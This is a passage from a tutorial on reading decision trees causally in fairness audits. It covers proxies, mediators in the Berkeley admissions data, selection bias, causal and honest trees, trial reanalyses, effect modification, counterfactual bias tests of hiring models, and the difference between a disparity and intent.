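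A tree may split on a variable because it is a proxy for something else, as "husband" was for sex and marriage in the census data. Changing a proxy does not necessarily change the outcome. If housing is only a proxy for savings, a renter who spends all their savings on a home could become more likely to be refused.

Leaving a protected attribute out of the variables does not always remove its influence. Pfohl and colleagues show that when the other characteristics almost identify a person's group, the best model without group membership predicts nearly as well as the best model with it. A large enough tree could likewise separate the groups without splitting on group membership.

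The opposite mistake is to assume that a variable missing from the tree does not matter. Stivanello, Rucci and colleagues (2014), in *Determinants of cesarean delivery*, grew a tree on the records of 213,539 women who gave birth in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. It had five leaves:

```
All women: 30.3% had a cesarean
|-- Earlier cesarean: 93.1%
|-- No earlier cesarean
    |-- Baby in an abnormal position: 90.6%
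    |-- Normal position
        |-- Fetal distress recorded: 88.4%
        |-- No fetal distress recorded
            |-- Placental problem or bleeding before birth: 94.0%
            |-- None of these: 14.9%
```

Cord prolapse, an emergency in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, does not appear in the tree, although 135 of the 138 women who had it had a cesarean. Stivanello and colleagues explain that the condition was too rare to affect the tree. The formula for a split's gain gives about 63 for separating these women from everyone else, compared with about 10,500 for separating women with a previous cesarean.

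The tree also does not split on time of delivery, although 35.9% of daytime births and 18.8% of night-time births were by cesarean. This is possibly because hospitals schedule many repeat cesareans for the day, so the split on previous cesareans may already have captured part of the gap. A split on time of day would not have shown that it causes cesareans, because the decision to operate often determines the hour of birth.

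### The Berkeley tree and mediators

The Berkeley admissions tree splits on department first and on sex only within departments A and B. Women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. If sex influenced where people applied, department is a mediator between sex and admission, but researchers disagree about what that implies.

One view is that department accounts for the gap. *Fair Enough?* (2023) concludes that there was no direct discrimination and that the whole disparity came from applicants' choices, though its diagram also allows for hidden confounding. In the six-department table, 557 of the 1,835 women were admitted. If each department had admitted women at the rate it admitted men, the number would have been 555.

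This calculation estimates what Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, describe as the *natural direct effect*. It corresponds to an imaginary experiment in which women apply to the same departments but write "male" on the form:

```
Effect = sum over departments of
         (men's admission rate − women's admission rate)
         × share of women who applied there
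```

The result is close to zero partly because gaps in different departments cancel out, so it does not show that every department treated men and women alike. Department A admitted women at a rate 20 percentage points above men's, while C and E admitted them at rates 3 to 4 points below. In the reverse experiment, which applies women's admission rates to the male applicants, the departments would have admitted 1,389 men instead of 1,198, because so many men applied to A.

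The other view is that department is part of how the disadvantage arose. According to *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), the original Berkeley analysis concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards fields that were more crowded and less well funded. The outcome can then be unfair even if no admissions decision was biased. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this explanation a "pipeline problem" and describes the question of discrimination as far from resolved. For example, a department could have discouraged women from applying, and their choices would then partly reflect its conduct.

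These views answer different questions. An analyst should hold department fixed to find out whether committees treated applicants to the same department differently, but not to find out whether women had the same chance of a graduate education, because that would remove one of the ways their chances could differ. The choice depends on whether differences that arise through the mediator are acceptable, as *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) notes, and a tree's splits can't be used to decide that.

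Holding department fixed can also give the wrong answer about committees. Bhadane and colleagues revive an objection that the statistician William Kruskal put to Peter Bickel, one of the authors of the original analysis: something unrecorded may affect both where people apply and whether they get in. Suppose a department attracts only well-prepared women but both well-prepared and less prepared men:

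| Applicants | Number | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Well-prepared men | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Less prepared men | 50 | 20 (40%) |
| Well-prepared women | 100 | 50 (50%) |

The department admits 50% of each sex, yet a well-prepared woman has a lower chance of admission than a well-prepared man. The same mechanism could make department A appear biased against men if the women who applied there were unusually strong.

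Bhadane and colleagues developed a test that allows for such hidden confounders, based on inequalities the computer scientist Judea Pearl published in 1995. Suppose sex has no direct effect on admission, and the men and women in the applicant pool are equally well prepared overall. If everyone in the pool applied to a given department, it would then accept the same share of men as of women. The percentage of all men who apply there and get in cannot exceed the share it would accept, and the percentage of all women who apply there and are rejected cannot exceed the share it would reject. Those two shares add up to 100%, so the two percentages cannot total more than 100%. A higher total would be evidence of a direct effect.

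The data from the six departments could not have failed this test, whatever the admission decisions. Department C received 12% of the men's applications and 32% of the women's, the highest combined figure. Even if it had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the total would have been 44%. If hidden confounding could take any form, the six-department counts can neither establish a direct effect of sex nor rule one out. An investigator would need more information, such as applicants' grades and test scores.

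### Selection into the records

Applicants to one department, people stopped by the police, and students admitted to a college are all selected groups. Looking only at a selected group can create a gap in outcome rates that does not exist in the wider population.

Suppose 400 people apply to a college, with 100 for each combination of a high or low test score and a good or poor interview, so the two results are unrelated. The college admits the 300 who have a high score, a good interview or both. Among those admitted, everyone with a poor interview has a high score, but only half of those with a good interview do. A decision tree trained on the admitted students to predict high scores would split on the interview, even though interviewing well does not lower anyone's test score.

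Selection can also hide a gap. Suppose a file of police stops contains these records:

| Group | Reason for the stop | People stopped | Arrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Serious | 100 | 60 (60%) |
| A | Minor | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| B | Serious | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| B | Minor | 100 | 10 (10%) |

Police arrested 30% of the people they stopped in each group, so splitting everyone by group has no gain. But for the same kind of stop, the arrest rate was 10 points higher in group A. The gap disappears in the total because officers stopped many more members of A for minor reasons, and those stops led to arrest less often. If the two groups are the same size, a member of A was twice as likely to be stopped and arrested, but an auditor could not work this out from a file of only the people stopped.

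Pfohl and colleagues explain that a model fitted to selected records still works for everyone if selection depended only on characteristics the model uses, but may not if selection also depended on the outcome. In one of their simulations, people with the outcome had a 50% chance of entering the data if they belonged to one group and a 25% chance if they belonged to the other. People without the outcome had an 80% chance in both groups. Among people whose true risk of the outcome was 20%, the outcome rate in the selected data would be about 14% in the first group and 7% in the second. A tree might therefore split on group even though these people's true risks were the same.

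### The order of splits and the position of cuts

The gain of a split depends on how many people it separates, so a factor with a weak influence on many people can rank above one with a strong influence on a few, such as cord prolapse. The order of splits from the top of a tree down is therefore not a ranking of causes by importance.

The order of the splits also depends on which variables the analyst includes. In the survey of transgender and gender-diverse adults by Stanton and colleagues, the first tree for suicidal thoughts split first on age. When the researchers added psychological and social measures, the tree split first on recent psychiatric distress, but accuracy rose only from 60.4% to 60.8%. The participants and their answers were the same, so the first split changed only because the list of variables was longer.

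A tree can leave out a cause because it already splits on that cause's effects. Suppose poverty causes asthma only by leading to damp housing. Once a tree has split on damp, splitting on poverty as well won't improve its predictions, even though poverty is a cause of asthma.

A cut-point can also be mistaken for a place where the outcome rate changes sharply. Suppose a bank's applicants are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 70, and its refusal rate rises steadily from 10% for the youngest to 35% for the oldest. As with the ranked hospitals, CART splits a steady rise in the middle, so it cuts at age 45. The leaves have refusal rates of about 16% and 29%, but the rate is 22% at age 44 and 23% at 46. If the bank had no applicants over 50, the cut would move to 35.

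The age split in Stanton and colleagues' tree was at 39, almost the same as the sample's average age of 39.4. A gradual trend with age could produce a split near the average even if there were no threshold. A real threshold can also show up in the wrong place. For example, Debelak planted a break at age 25, but grouping ages by decade moved it to 35. An analyst who suspects a threshold can plot the outcome rate against age and look for a jump, or look for a rule that takes effect at that age.

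### When equal performance should not be expected

The same caution applies to trees grown on a model's errors. A gap in performance between groups suggests to many auditors that the developer did a worse job for one of them. Pfohl and colleagues, in a paper at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, show that the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups when the groups' circumstances differ. More data would not remove the gap. They describe four simple ways in which groups can differ:

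| Name | How the groups differ | What can account for a performance gap |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | One group has more high-risk characteristics, but people with the same characteristics have the same risk | The mix of characteristics |
| Outcome shift | People with the same characteristics have different risks because of something unrecorded | Neither the mix of characteristics nor the outcome rate alone |
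| Label shift | An illness is more common in one group but looks the same in everyone who has it | The outcome rate, if the model ignores group membership |
| Presentation shift | The illness is equally common in both groups but looks different | Neither the mix of characteristics nor the outcome rate alone |

Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once. In all four cases, if the model uses group membership and predicts everyone's risk correctly, the performance gap comes from differences between the groups in the mix of predicted risks.

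Suppose a model correctly gives some patients a 5% risk of death and others a 40% risk. If it predicts survival for everyone, it will be wrong about 5% of the low-risk patients and 40% of the high-risk patients. In group A, 80% of patients are low-risk, so the error rate is 12%. In group B, only 40% are low-risk, so the error rate is 26%. The model is equally accurate in both groups for patients with the same risk.

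To check whether a group's error rate differs because of its mix of characteristics, Pfohl and colleagues reweight the whole population to match that mix and then compare error rates. A population reweighted to match group B would have an error rate of 26%, the same as B's, so the mix accounts for the gap between B and the whole population. If B's error rate were 31%, the remaining 5 points would need another explanation.

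They tried this on Californian census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in recorded characteristics accounted for much of the variation in performance for a model that predicted incomes above $50,000, but generally not for one that predicted enrolment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity to the insurance model improved its predictions for nearly every group.

A bad model that ignores group membership can pass the check, because it may be equally bad for similar people in both groups. For example, a developer might have collected too little data on high-risk patients, most of whom belong to group B. Reweighting would attribute B's higher error rate to its mix of patients, even though better data could reduce that error rate. Attributing a gap to the mix of patients also doesn't justify it, since group B may have more high-risk patients because of worse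 housing or medical care.

### Causal wording in published studies

Titles and abstracts often use stronger causal language than the analysis supports. Stivanello and colleagues call their cesarean study an analysis of "determinants", and their abstract reports that the variables in the tree "account for more than 60% of all cesarean deliveries". The four leaves with high cesarean rates contained 60.7% of the operations, but this does not establish that the conditions defining those leaves were the reason for each operation. The other 39% were in the large leaf of women with none of those conditions.

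The full text is more careful. It mostly uses "predictors", and it considers the possibility that doctors sometimes record fetal distress afterwards to justify an operation. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 women have identical symptoms and doctors operate on 300 of them. If the doctors then record distress for 270 of these women and for 30 of the other 700, the women with recorded distress will have a cesarean rate of 90%, although distress played no part in the decisions.

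Stivanello and colleagues grew a second tree that left out fetal distress and dystocia (difficult labour). Earlier cesareans and the baby's position remained the most important variables, and the share of deliveries classified correctly fell only from 86.5% to 84.8%. They also warn that staff may document risk factors more thoroughly for women who have cesareans, and that some hospitals may misuse the code for an abnormal position.

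The study's conclusion that cesareans are done mainly for clinical reasons is plausible for many of these women, since doctors do operate because of severe bleeding. But the evidence for this comes from medical knowledge, not from the tree. The data did not include staffing or women's preferences, which the study acknowledges might also affect the decision.

Stanton and colleagues' abstract describes risk as "primarily influenced by" age, racial identity, distress and other characteristics. This is hard to accept for distress because the questionnaire measured distress over the past 30 days, but participants first had suicidal thoughts at a median age of between 12 and 14, depending on gender identity. For many of them, the thoughts began decades before those 30 days. Past thoughts and present distress may instead share a long-standing cause.

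The split on age is also hard to interpret. Older people have had more years to have such thoughts, yet they reported them less often. Younger generations may have faced different pressures, older participants may have been less willing to report their thoughts or may have forgotten them, or the people who struggled most may have been less likely to live long enough to take part. The paper discusses the problem of timing and states that only "limited conclusions can be drawn". It mostly uses "associated with", which is accurate.

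### Trees as a source of hypotheses

A tree can still be a good start to causal research. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues argue that researchers can use its groups to gain insight into mechanisms and identify possible interventions for particular people. In their tree of daily calorie intake, two groups ate about 455 and 487 calories more than the average after adjustment for age, sex and body mass index. One group snacked heavily but was not especially hungry, while the other was hungrier and generally snacked less. They suggest that the first group might benefit from fewer opportunities to snack, and the second from help with managing cravings.

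This idea is useful because it is specific enough to test, but the evidence for it is thin. Only about 3% of the sample, or roughly seven of the 226 participants, fall within the first group's range of snacking. Snack calories are also part of total calories, so a split on snacking partly restates the outcome. Venkatasubramaniam and colleagues themselves warn that trees do not estimate causal effects in this kind of analysis.

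A split is most worth following up when the group reappears in new data, the variable was measured before the outcome, and someone could change that variable. The proposed mechanism should also lead to a prediction that rival explanations do not. If convenience drives snacking in the first group, removing snacks from the office should reduce that group's total intake more than the hungrier group's. If the first group makes up the difference at dinner, the explanation is wrong.

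Some uses of a tree do not need a causal explanation. A clinic can offer extra check-ups to a group with a high rate of illness without knowing why the rate is high, as long as the pattern holds for new patients. The clinic does need to know whether the check-ups help, which is a separate causal question.

### Wording the findings

A tree and simple comparisons within its leaves can support the sentences on the left, but those on the right need further evidence.

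| Supported | Not supported by the tree alone |
|---|---|
| The bank refused half of the renters who were new to their jobs. | The bank refused them because they rented. |
| People who took the budgeting course had a higher refusal rate. | The course harmed their chances. |
| The model's scores were further below the true scores for boys than for girls. | The model penalises boys for being boys. |
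| Women applied more often to departments with low admission rates. | Berkeley did not discriminate against women. |
| The tree did not split on sex. | Sex made no difference to the decision. |
| Police arrested the same share of the people they stopped in each group. | Police treated the two groups equally. |
| The first split was on time in the job. | Time in the job is the most important cause of refusal. |
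| Applicants over 45 had a higher refusal rate than younger ones. | Something changes at 45. |
| The model was wrong more often about group B. | The developer built a worse model for group B. |
| Most women with recorded fetal distress had a cesarean. | Fetal distress was the reason for their operations. |

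## Testing for causes with experiments and causal trees

To learn whether renting causes refusals, an auditor has to find out what the bank would have decided about the same renters if they had owned their homes. An experiment can often provide that comparison.

### Changing one input to a model

When software makes the decision, the experiment is easy to run. The auditor changes "rents" to "owns" on an application and runs the model again. If the decision changes, the housing entry caused the change, because nothing else differed. Repeating this for everyone in a leaf shows how many of the leaf's refusals depend on that entry.

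Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 language models this way. They wrote 24,024 pairs of applicant profiles for about 6,000 real job postings. The profiles in each pair were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. Each model gave a yes-or-no answer on whether to offer a phone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, selected only the applicant with the white name in 953 pairs and only the applicant with the Black name in 443. The difference is 510 pairs, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names. None of the 13 models released later significantly favoured white names, and nine favoured Black names by 0.4 to 3.0 points. Only one of the models is from 2023, so this is weak evidence of a trend across generations.

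The average gap can be much smaller than the share of decisions that depend on the name. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favour of Black names, 3.0 percentage points, but swapping the name changed its answer in 3,643 pairs, or 15%. Most of these changes cancelled out, since roughly 2,180 favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. An auditor should report both the average gap and the share of answers that changed.

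An input-change test can also show no effect where there is a large disparity. The bank described earlier refused 25% of women and 15% of men, although its decisions depended on working hours and not on sex. Changing "female" to "male" would not alter any decision, because the entry for sex has no effect. The disparity comes from the difference in working hours between women and men.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) measured how much of a disparity can remain after everyone is given the same protected attributes. Barach had no access to commercial hiring software, so used a model trained on the Adult Income census records instead and counted a high income as "advance to the next stage". Women advanced at 0.078 times the rate of men. Barach then set sex, race and an indicator for being over 40 to the same values for everyone and ran the model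 again. Replacing the decisions that changed raised the ratio to 0.449, still far below the 0.80 that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which are correlated with sex but which Barach treated as legitimate qualifications.

Much of the improvement in the ratio came from rejecting people the model had originally advanced. The reset changed 8.0% of decisions, but only 0.9% went from rejection to advancement, so the other 7.1% must have gone from advancement to rejection. The share of people advanced would therefore fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%.

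Changing only one fact is harder in free text. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, who work mainly at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describe a method in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026). They use language models to write fictional résumés and then add a sign of the applicant's sex, age, disability, language or place of residence. They caution that the rewriting may also change how qualified the applicant seems. To limit this, they start with a neutral résumé and tell the model to preserve the qualifications when it adds the sign. They illustrated the method with 100 fictional candidates and five jobs. One of the borderline warnings concerned the neutral résumés, so a warning does not necessarily indicate a demographic effect.

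All these tests measure how a model's prediction changes when an input changes. Typing a higher income into a loan application may lower the predicted risk, but it does not make the applicant more likely to repay.

### Matched applications

An auditor cannot test a loan officer by resubmitting an application with one fact changed, because the officer may remember the first one. Researchers instead send fictional job applications to real employers and vary the name. Gao and colleagues summarise two well-known American studies of this kind. In 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan reported that applications with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks from employers in Boston and Chicago than those with Black-sounding names, a gap of roughly 3.2 percentage points over the 6.5% rate for Black-sounding names. In 2022, Kline, Rose and Walters reported a gap of 1.6 percentage points from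 about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies.

Detecting such small gaps takes many applications. A simple comparison would need about 1,100 applications with each kind of name to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2004 gap. The 2022 study sent each company an average of about 770 applications across both kinds of name. Matched applications are therefore better for measuring discrimination across a labour market than at a single employer.

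The other limits of résumé experiments resemble those of input-change tests. A name may suggest social class as well as race. Because the résumés in a pair are equally strong, the experiment does not measure any disadvantage that kept real applicants from getting the same education or work history.

The name may also have a much larger effect in a few types of job than it does on average. Finding those jobs requires a tree that splits the data by differences in the effect of the name, not by differences in the callback rate.

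### Causal trees

A *treatment* is anything whose effect a researcher wants to measure, such as a drug, a course or the name on an application. Each person has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), what would happen with the treatment, and Y(0), what would happen without it. The treatment effect for that person is Y(1) − Y(0), which nobody can observe because each person either receives the treatment or does not. As Athey and Imbens (2016) explain in *The State of Applied Econometrics*, random assignment makes the treated and untreated groups the same on average, so the difference between their average outcomes is an unbiased estimate of the average effect.

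The same two economists introduced the *causal tree* in 2016. It divides people by recorded characteristics, as CART does, but looks for groups with different treatment effects. If the same share of every group receives the treatment, a simple version of the splitting rule is:

```
Effect = outcome rate of treated people − outcome rate of untreated people

Gain   = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × (effect in group 1 − effect in group 2)²
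```

This is CART's formula with effects in place of outcome rates. Athey and Imbens's rule also penalises splits that would make the effect estimates imprecise.

Suppose the invented bank offers places on its budgeting course by lottery to half of 1,600 applicants, and all the winners attend. It then decides on their loans:

| Applicants | Refused without course | Refused with course | Effect | Refused overall |
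|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy debts, borrowed before | 120 of 200 (60%) | 118 of 200 (59%) | −1 point | 59.5% |
| Heavy debts, first loan | 110 of 200 (55%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | −15 points | 47.5% |
| Light debts, first loan | 50 of 200 (25%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | −17 points | 16.5% |
| Light debts, borrowed before | 26 of 200 (13%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | −3 points | 11.5% |

The group with the highest refusal rate benefits least from the course. An ordinary tree and a causal tree would divide these applicants differently:

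| First split | Refusal rates | Gain for CART | Effects | Gain for causal tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy / light debts | 53.5% / 14.0% | 62.4 | −8 / −10 points | 0.2 |
| First loan / borrowed before | 32.0% / 35.5% | 0.5 | −16 / −2 points | 7.8 |

CART splits on debts because they are strongly related to refusal. The causal tree splits on borrowing history, which is almost unrelated to refusal but strongly related to how much the course helps. If the bank had 800 places on the course, giving them to applicants with heavy debts would prevent about 64 refusals, while giving them to first-time borrowers would prevent about 128.

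#### Honest estimation

A causal tree can exaggerate differences in effects just as CART exaggerates differences in outcome rates. Athey and Imbens address this with honest estimation, the sample splitting described earlier.

The estimates are less precise because every group needs enough treated and untreated people in both parts of the data. In the lottery, the effects for first-time and earlier borrowers differ by 14 points. If the bank had chosen these two groups in advance, it could use all 1,600 records, and the 95% interval for the difference would run from 5 to 23 points. If it reserved half the records for choosing the groups and found the same rates in the other half, the interval would run from 1 to 27 points. Detecting a difference between two effects generally takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

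*Selective inference for pruned interaction trees with known unequal variances* (Nakamura, 2026) extends the Tree-Values method, which needs no sample splitting, to treatment effects. In some small simulated trials, the extended method found the right split more often than honest estimation with half the data. Its intervals for the first split were sometimes shorter, but those for deeper splits could be much wider. Its exact guarantee requires normally distributed outcomes with known variances.

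Honest estimation makes the estimates in the leaves more reliable, but does not ensure that the differences between leaves are real. In *Co-Supervised Tree Synthesis for Interpretable Subgroup Identification and Honest Treatment Effect Inference*, Kuriabov, Tong and Li (2026) simulated trials with 1,000 people in which the treatment had the same effect on everyone. Causal trees still split the population in more than half of these trials. The honest 95% intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time, so a reader who checked them would often have seen that the groups did not clearly differ.

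### Four methods and one HIV trial

Kuriabov and colleagues then compared their new method, CausalSynthTree, with three other tree methods on ACTG175, a trial that randomly assigned 2,139 people with HIV to treatments. They compared 532 patients on one drug with 1,607 on other regimens, mostly drug combinations. The outcome was the change in CD4 count, a measure of immune cells, after 20 weeks. The average benefit of the other regimens over that drug was about 50 cells per cubic millimetre.

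The methods differ in how they estimate effects that nobody can observe:

- **CART on rescaled outcomes** multiplies each outcome by 4/3 in the larger treatment group and by −4 in the smaller one. The average of these values in any group of patients estimates the treatment effect there.
- **Virtual Twins** uses a random forest to predict each patient's outcome under both treatments, then grows a CART tree on the differences.
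- **Causal distillation** grows a CART tree on effects predicted by a causal forest, which combines many causal trees.
- **CausalSynthTree** also uses a causal forest, but checks its predictions against rescaled outcomes and prunes splits that do not improve the fit on held-out data.

Each method ran on 50 random divisions of the data:

| Method | Leaves | First split |
|---|---|---|
| CART on rescaled outcomes | At least 4 | Months of earlier HIV treatment in all 50 |
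| Virtual Twins | At least 4 | Starting CD4 count in 34 |
| Causal distillation | At least 5, about 11 on average | Moved between starting CD4 count, weight and months of earlier treatment |
| CausalSynthTree | 1 | No split in any of the 50 |

Only the causal distillation tree's first split varied in this way. CART on rescaled outcomes made the same first split every time, but direct tests gave little support to its choice or to that of Virtual Twins. The p-values were 0.27 for months of earlier treatment and 0.67 for starting CD4 count. A joint test of all 12 recorded characteristics gave 0.44. Kuriabov and colleagues call a consistent but poorly supported split like this "a stable false discovery". The 50 divisions share most of their patients, as resampled records do, so the same chance pattern can appear in many of them.

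CausalSynthTree's single leaf does not prove that everyone benefited equally, because the trial was too small to rule out differences that might matter to a doctor. When Kuriabov and colleagues simulated outcomes for the same patients and added a subgroup difference, the method began to detect the difference only when it was twice the average benefit, and found it about half the time when it was three times the average.

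On data from a colon cancer trial with 563 patients, CausalSynthTree split in 19 of the 50 runs, most often on sex. Chemotherapy reduced the five-year recurrence rate by 28 percentage points among men and 8 among women, but the p-value for the difference was 0.052, and sex was one of nine characteristics examined. Kuriabov and colleagues treat the difference as a hypothesis for further study.

### Effect modifiers

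Even if a new trial confirmed that men benefit more from the chemotherapy, it would not show that being male causes the larger benefit. Sex would be an *effect modifier*, a characteristic that the treatment effect varies with, but something else that differs between men and women could cause that variation.

Suppose the budgeting course helps only people who have never kept a budget, and lowers their refusal rate by 20 points. If 80% of first-time borrowers and 10% of earlier borrowers have never kept one, the average effects are 16 and 2 points, as in the lottery. A causal tree that has no record of budgeting will split on borrowing history. The bank can use this split to decide whom to invite. But if it gave first-time borrowers a small starter loan, they would become earlier borrowers without learning to budget, and the course would help them as much as before.

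The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele separated these two ideas in 2009. *Incorporating concepts and methods from causal inference into life course epidemiology* illustrates the distinction with childhood nutrition, adult nutrition and diabetes. Effect modification means that improving adult nutrition has different effects on people who had good and poor nutrition as children. *Interaction*, in the causal sense, means that the effect of adult nutrition would change if someone intervened to change childhood nutrition. With G for the group a person already belongs to, and Y(t, g) for the outcome if someone set both the treatment and the group, the two definitions are:

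```
Effect modification:
average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with G = 1
  ≠ average of Y(1) − Y(0) among people with G = 0

Interaction:
average of Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) over everyone
  ≠ average of Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) over everyone
```

Testing for the first definition requires randomly assigning only the treatment. To test for the second, the bank could randomly assign both the course and the starter loan, then check whether the loan changes how much the course helps.

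Effect modification makes sense even for characteristics that nobody could change. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives the example of asking whether attending weekly religious services affects people born in Australia and Egypt differently, without imagining that anyone's birthplace changes. *The use of race and ethnicity in air pollution epidemiology* explains that researchers who study an interaction must adjust for confounders of both causes, but those who study effect modification should not adjust for confounding between the modifier and the outcome. If pollution harms one ethnic group more because its members have less access to medical care, that difference is part of what the researchers want to describe.

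### Trees for data without random assignment

When people choose their own treatment, confounders can distort the comparison between treated and untreated people. Some trees are designed to prevent this by dividing people into groups in which the treated and untreated are alike.

BICauseTree, from Ter-Minassian, Szlak and colleagues (2024), in *Hierarchical Bias-Driven Stratification for Interpretable Causal Effect Estimation*, splits on the characteristic that differs most between treated and untreated people. For each characteristic, it calculates:

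```
Imbalance = |average among treated − average among untreated|
            / √(variance among treated + variance among untreated)
```

The method splits the data on the characteristic that is most unbalanced between treated and untreated people, at the value where the split is most strongly associated with treatment, then repeats the process in each new group. After pruning, it flags leaves in which nearly everyone or nearly no one received the treatment, because these offer no basis for comparison. It estimates the effect in each of the other leaves and averages the results.

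In the earlier budgeting example, where applicants chose whether to take the course, 75% of those who took it had heavy debts, compared with 17% of the others. The imbalance is 0.58 / √(0.19 + 0.14), or about 1.0, so BICauseTree would split on debts. Among people with heavy debts, the refusal rate is 10 points lower for those who took the course than for those who didn't. Among people with light debts, it is 5 points lower. Weighting these differences by group size (400 and 600 people) gives an average reduction of 7 points. Without the split, the course appears to raise the refusal rate by 15 points.

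The algorithm chooses the tree's splits without using outcomes, so it cannot pick groups because their effects look striking. But the most unbalanced characteristic may be unrelated to the outcome, in which case splitting on it uses up data without removing bias. Ter-Minassian and colleagues recommend the method for estimating an average effect, not for finding groups with different effects.

*De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) does both in two stages. The first splits the population to make the treated and untreated people in each group as similar as possible, comparing all the recorded characteristics at once. The second splits these balanced groups further to separate people who should receive different treatments. In the paper's version of the earlier job-training example, the first stage separates Black from non-Black people. The second might find that training helps older members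 of a group and harms younger ones. This stage looks for opposite effects, so it would not separate applicants with heavy debts from those with light debts in the budgeting example, where the course helps both.

Both methods assume *no unmeasured confounding*, meaning that people with the same recorded characteristics do not differ in some unrecorded way that affects both their treatment and their outcome. If course-takers are more careful with money in ways the bank does not record, the estimated effect in every leaf may be biased, even when the recorded characteristics are balanced.

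De-paradox Tree also assumes that none of the splitting variables is a *collider*, a variable that two others both influence. Splitting on a collider can create a false association, like the one between interviews and test scores among the admitted college students. For example, if a refusal and the course both make people more likely to complain to the bank, an analyst should leave complaints out of the splitting variables.

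Researchers cannot test for unmeasured confounding directly, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be to explain a result. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (Gui, Small and Ren, 2026) does this for subgroups of matched people, using a number called Γ (gamma). A Γ of 2 means that unrecorded differences could give one member of a matched pair up to twice the other's odds of being treated.

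For example, a study might have 60 pairs in which the bank refused only one of the two applicants. Each pair matches a course-taker with a similar applicant who skipped the course, and in 42 pairs the bank refused the one who skipped it. If the course had no effect and there was no hidden confounding, each applicant in a pair would be equally likely to be refused, and a result this lopsided would occur well under 1% of the time. If Γ is 2, hidden confounding could raise the chance that the bank refused the one who skipped the course to two-thirds in every pair, even if the course had no effect. A result at least this lopsided would then occur about a third of the time, so a hidden difference of that strength could explain it. Gui and colleagues combine this calculation with a limit on the false discovery rate across subgroups. Their findings from data on college and earnings fit the theory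 that the people least likely to attend college gain the most from it.

### Sex or race in the place of a treatment

*FairUDT* (Zahid, Ali and colleagues, 2025) adapts a related tree, the *uplift* tree, to look for discrimination. Marketers use uplift trees to find customers whose buying changes most when they receive a promotion. FairUDT substitutes the favoured group, such as men, for customers who received the promotion, and the deprived group, such as women, for those who did not. It then searches for splits that reveal large differences between the two groups' outcome rates.

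Terms borrowed from experiments, such as "effect", can mislead here because nobody assigned people to be men or women. In the Berkeley data, being male would have an "effect" of −17 points on admission to departments A and B. That disparity is real, but it could come from unrecorded differences in applicants' preparation. A FairUDT leaf is likewise best read as a group of people with similar recorded characteristics but unequal outcomes.

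Zahid and colleagues also change some of the recorded outcomes in leaves with large gaps, so that a model trained on the altered data will discriminate less. This may reduce the disparity in the model's decisions, but the size of a gap does not show which of the original decisions were wrong.

Researchers disagree about whether sex or race can have a causal effect at all. In 1986, the statistician Paul Holland defended the slogan "no causation without manipulation", which would mean that characteristics no experiment could change are not causes. Even a hypothetical comparison is hard to define. If a Black applicant had been born white, their school, neighbourhood, income and job might all have been different, and it is unclear which of these the comparison should change. In *Nonparametric Causal Decomposition of Group Disparities*, Yu and Elwert (2024) describe the causal effects of group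 membership as "possibly ill-defined".

Others think the question makes sense for a single decision. Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, quote a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". Matched applications come close to answering this because researchers can change the name on a form, but not a person's race. These experiments measure the effect of what an employer believes about an applicant, which both sides of the debate can accept as a cause. But holding everything else the same leaves out any effect that race had earlier in the applicant's life.

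Yu and Elwert avoid the problem by studying how a treatment that people could change contributes to a disparity. Suppose that without the budgeting course, the bank would approve 75% of group A and 70% of group B. In A, 60% take the course, which raises their chance of approval by 10 points. In B, 20% take it, and it raises theirs by 5 points. The approval rates are then 81% and 71%, and the gap divides as follows:

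| Source of the gap | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Gap without the course | 75 − 70 | 5 |
| More people in A take the course | (0.6 − 0.2) × 5 | 2 |
| The course helps people in A more | 0.6 × (10 − 5) | 3 |
| People who would benefit most are more likely to take it in A than in B | None in this example | 0 |
| Total | 81 − 71 | 10 |

Raising attendance in B to 60% would therefore close only 2 points of the 10-point gap. The calculation treats group membership as a description and the course as the cause, so it does not involve imagining a change in a person's race or sex. It relies on a sound estimate of the course's effect in each group, from an experiment or from data that record all the important confounders.

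## When a disparity is evidence of intent

People often conclude from a large disparity that someone intended it. That conclusion combines several claims about an organisation, and evidence for one may not support another.

Suppose an ethnic minority makes up 200 of the 1,000 applicants to the first invented bank, and 120 of the 200 renters who are new to their jobs. The bank refused half of the people in that leaf and 12.5% of everyone else, and ethnicity made no difference to the rate in either group. In total, it refused 70 of the 200 minority applicants (35%) and 130 of the 800 others (16%). Four claims about this bank need separate evidence:

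| Claim | Meaning | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Disparity | Minority applicants had a higher refusal rate | Counts of decisions |
| Use | A rule, model or loan officer took ethnicity into account | Written rules, code, input-change experiments |
| Knowledge | Someone at the bank knew that minority applicants would fare worse | Reports, emails, minutes |
| Purpose | Someone chose the rule at least partly because they would fare worse | Reasons that people gave at the time, and choices that are hard to explain otherwise |

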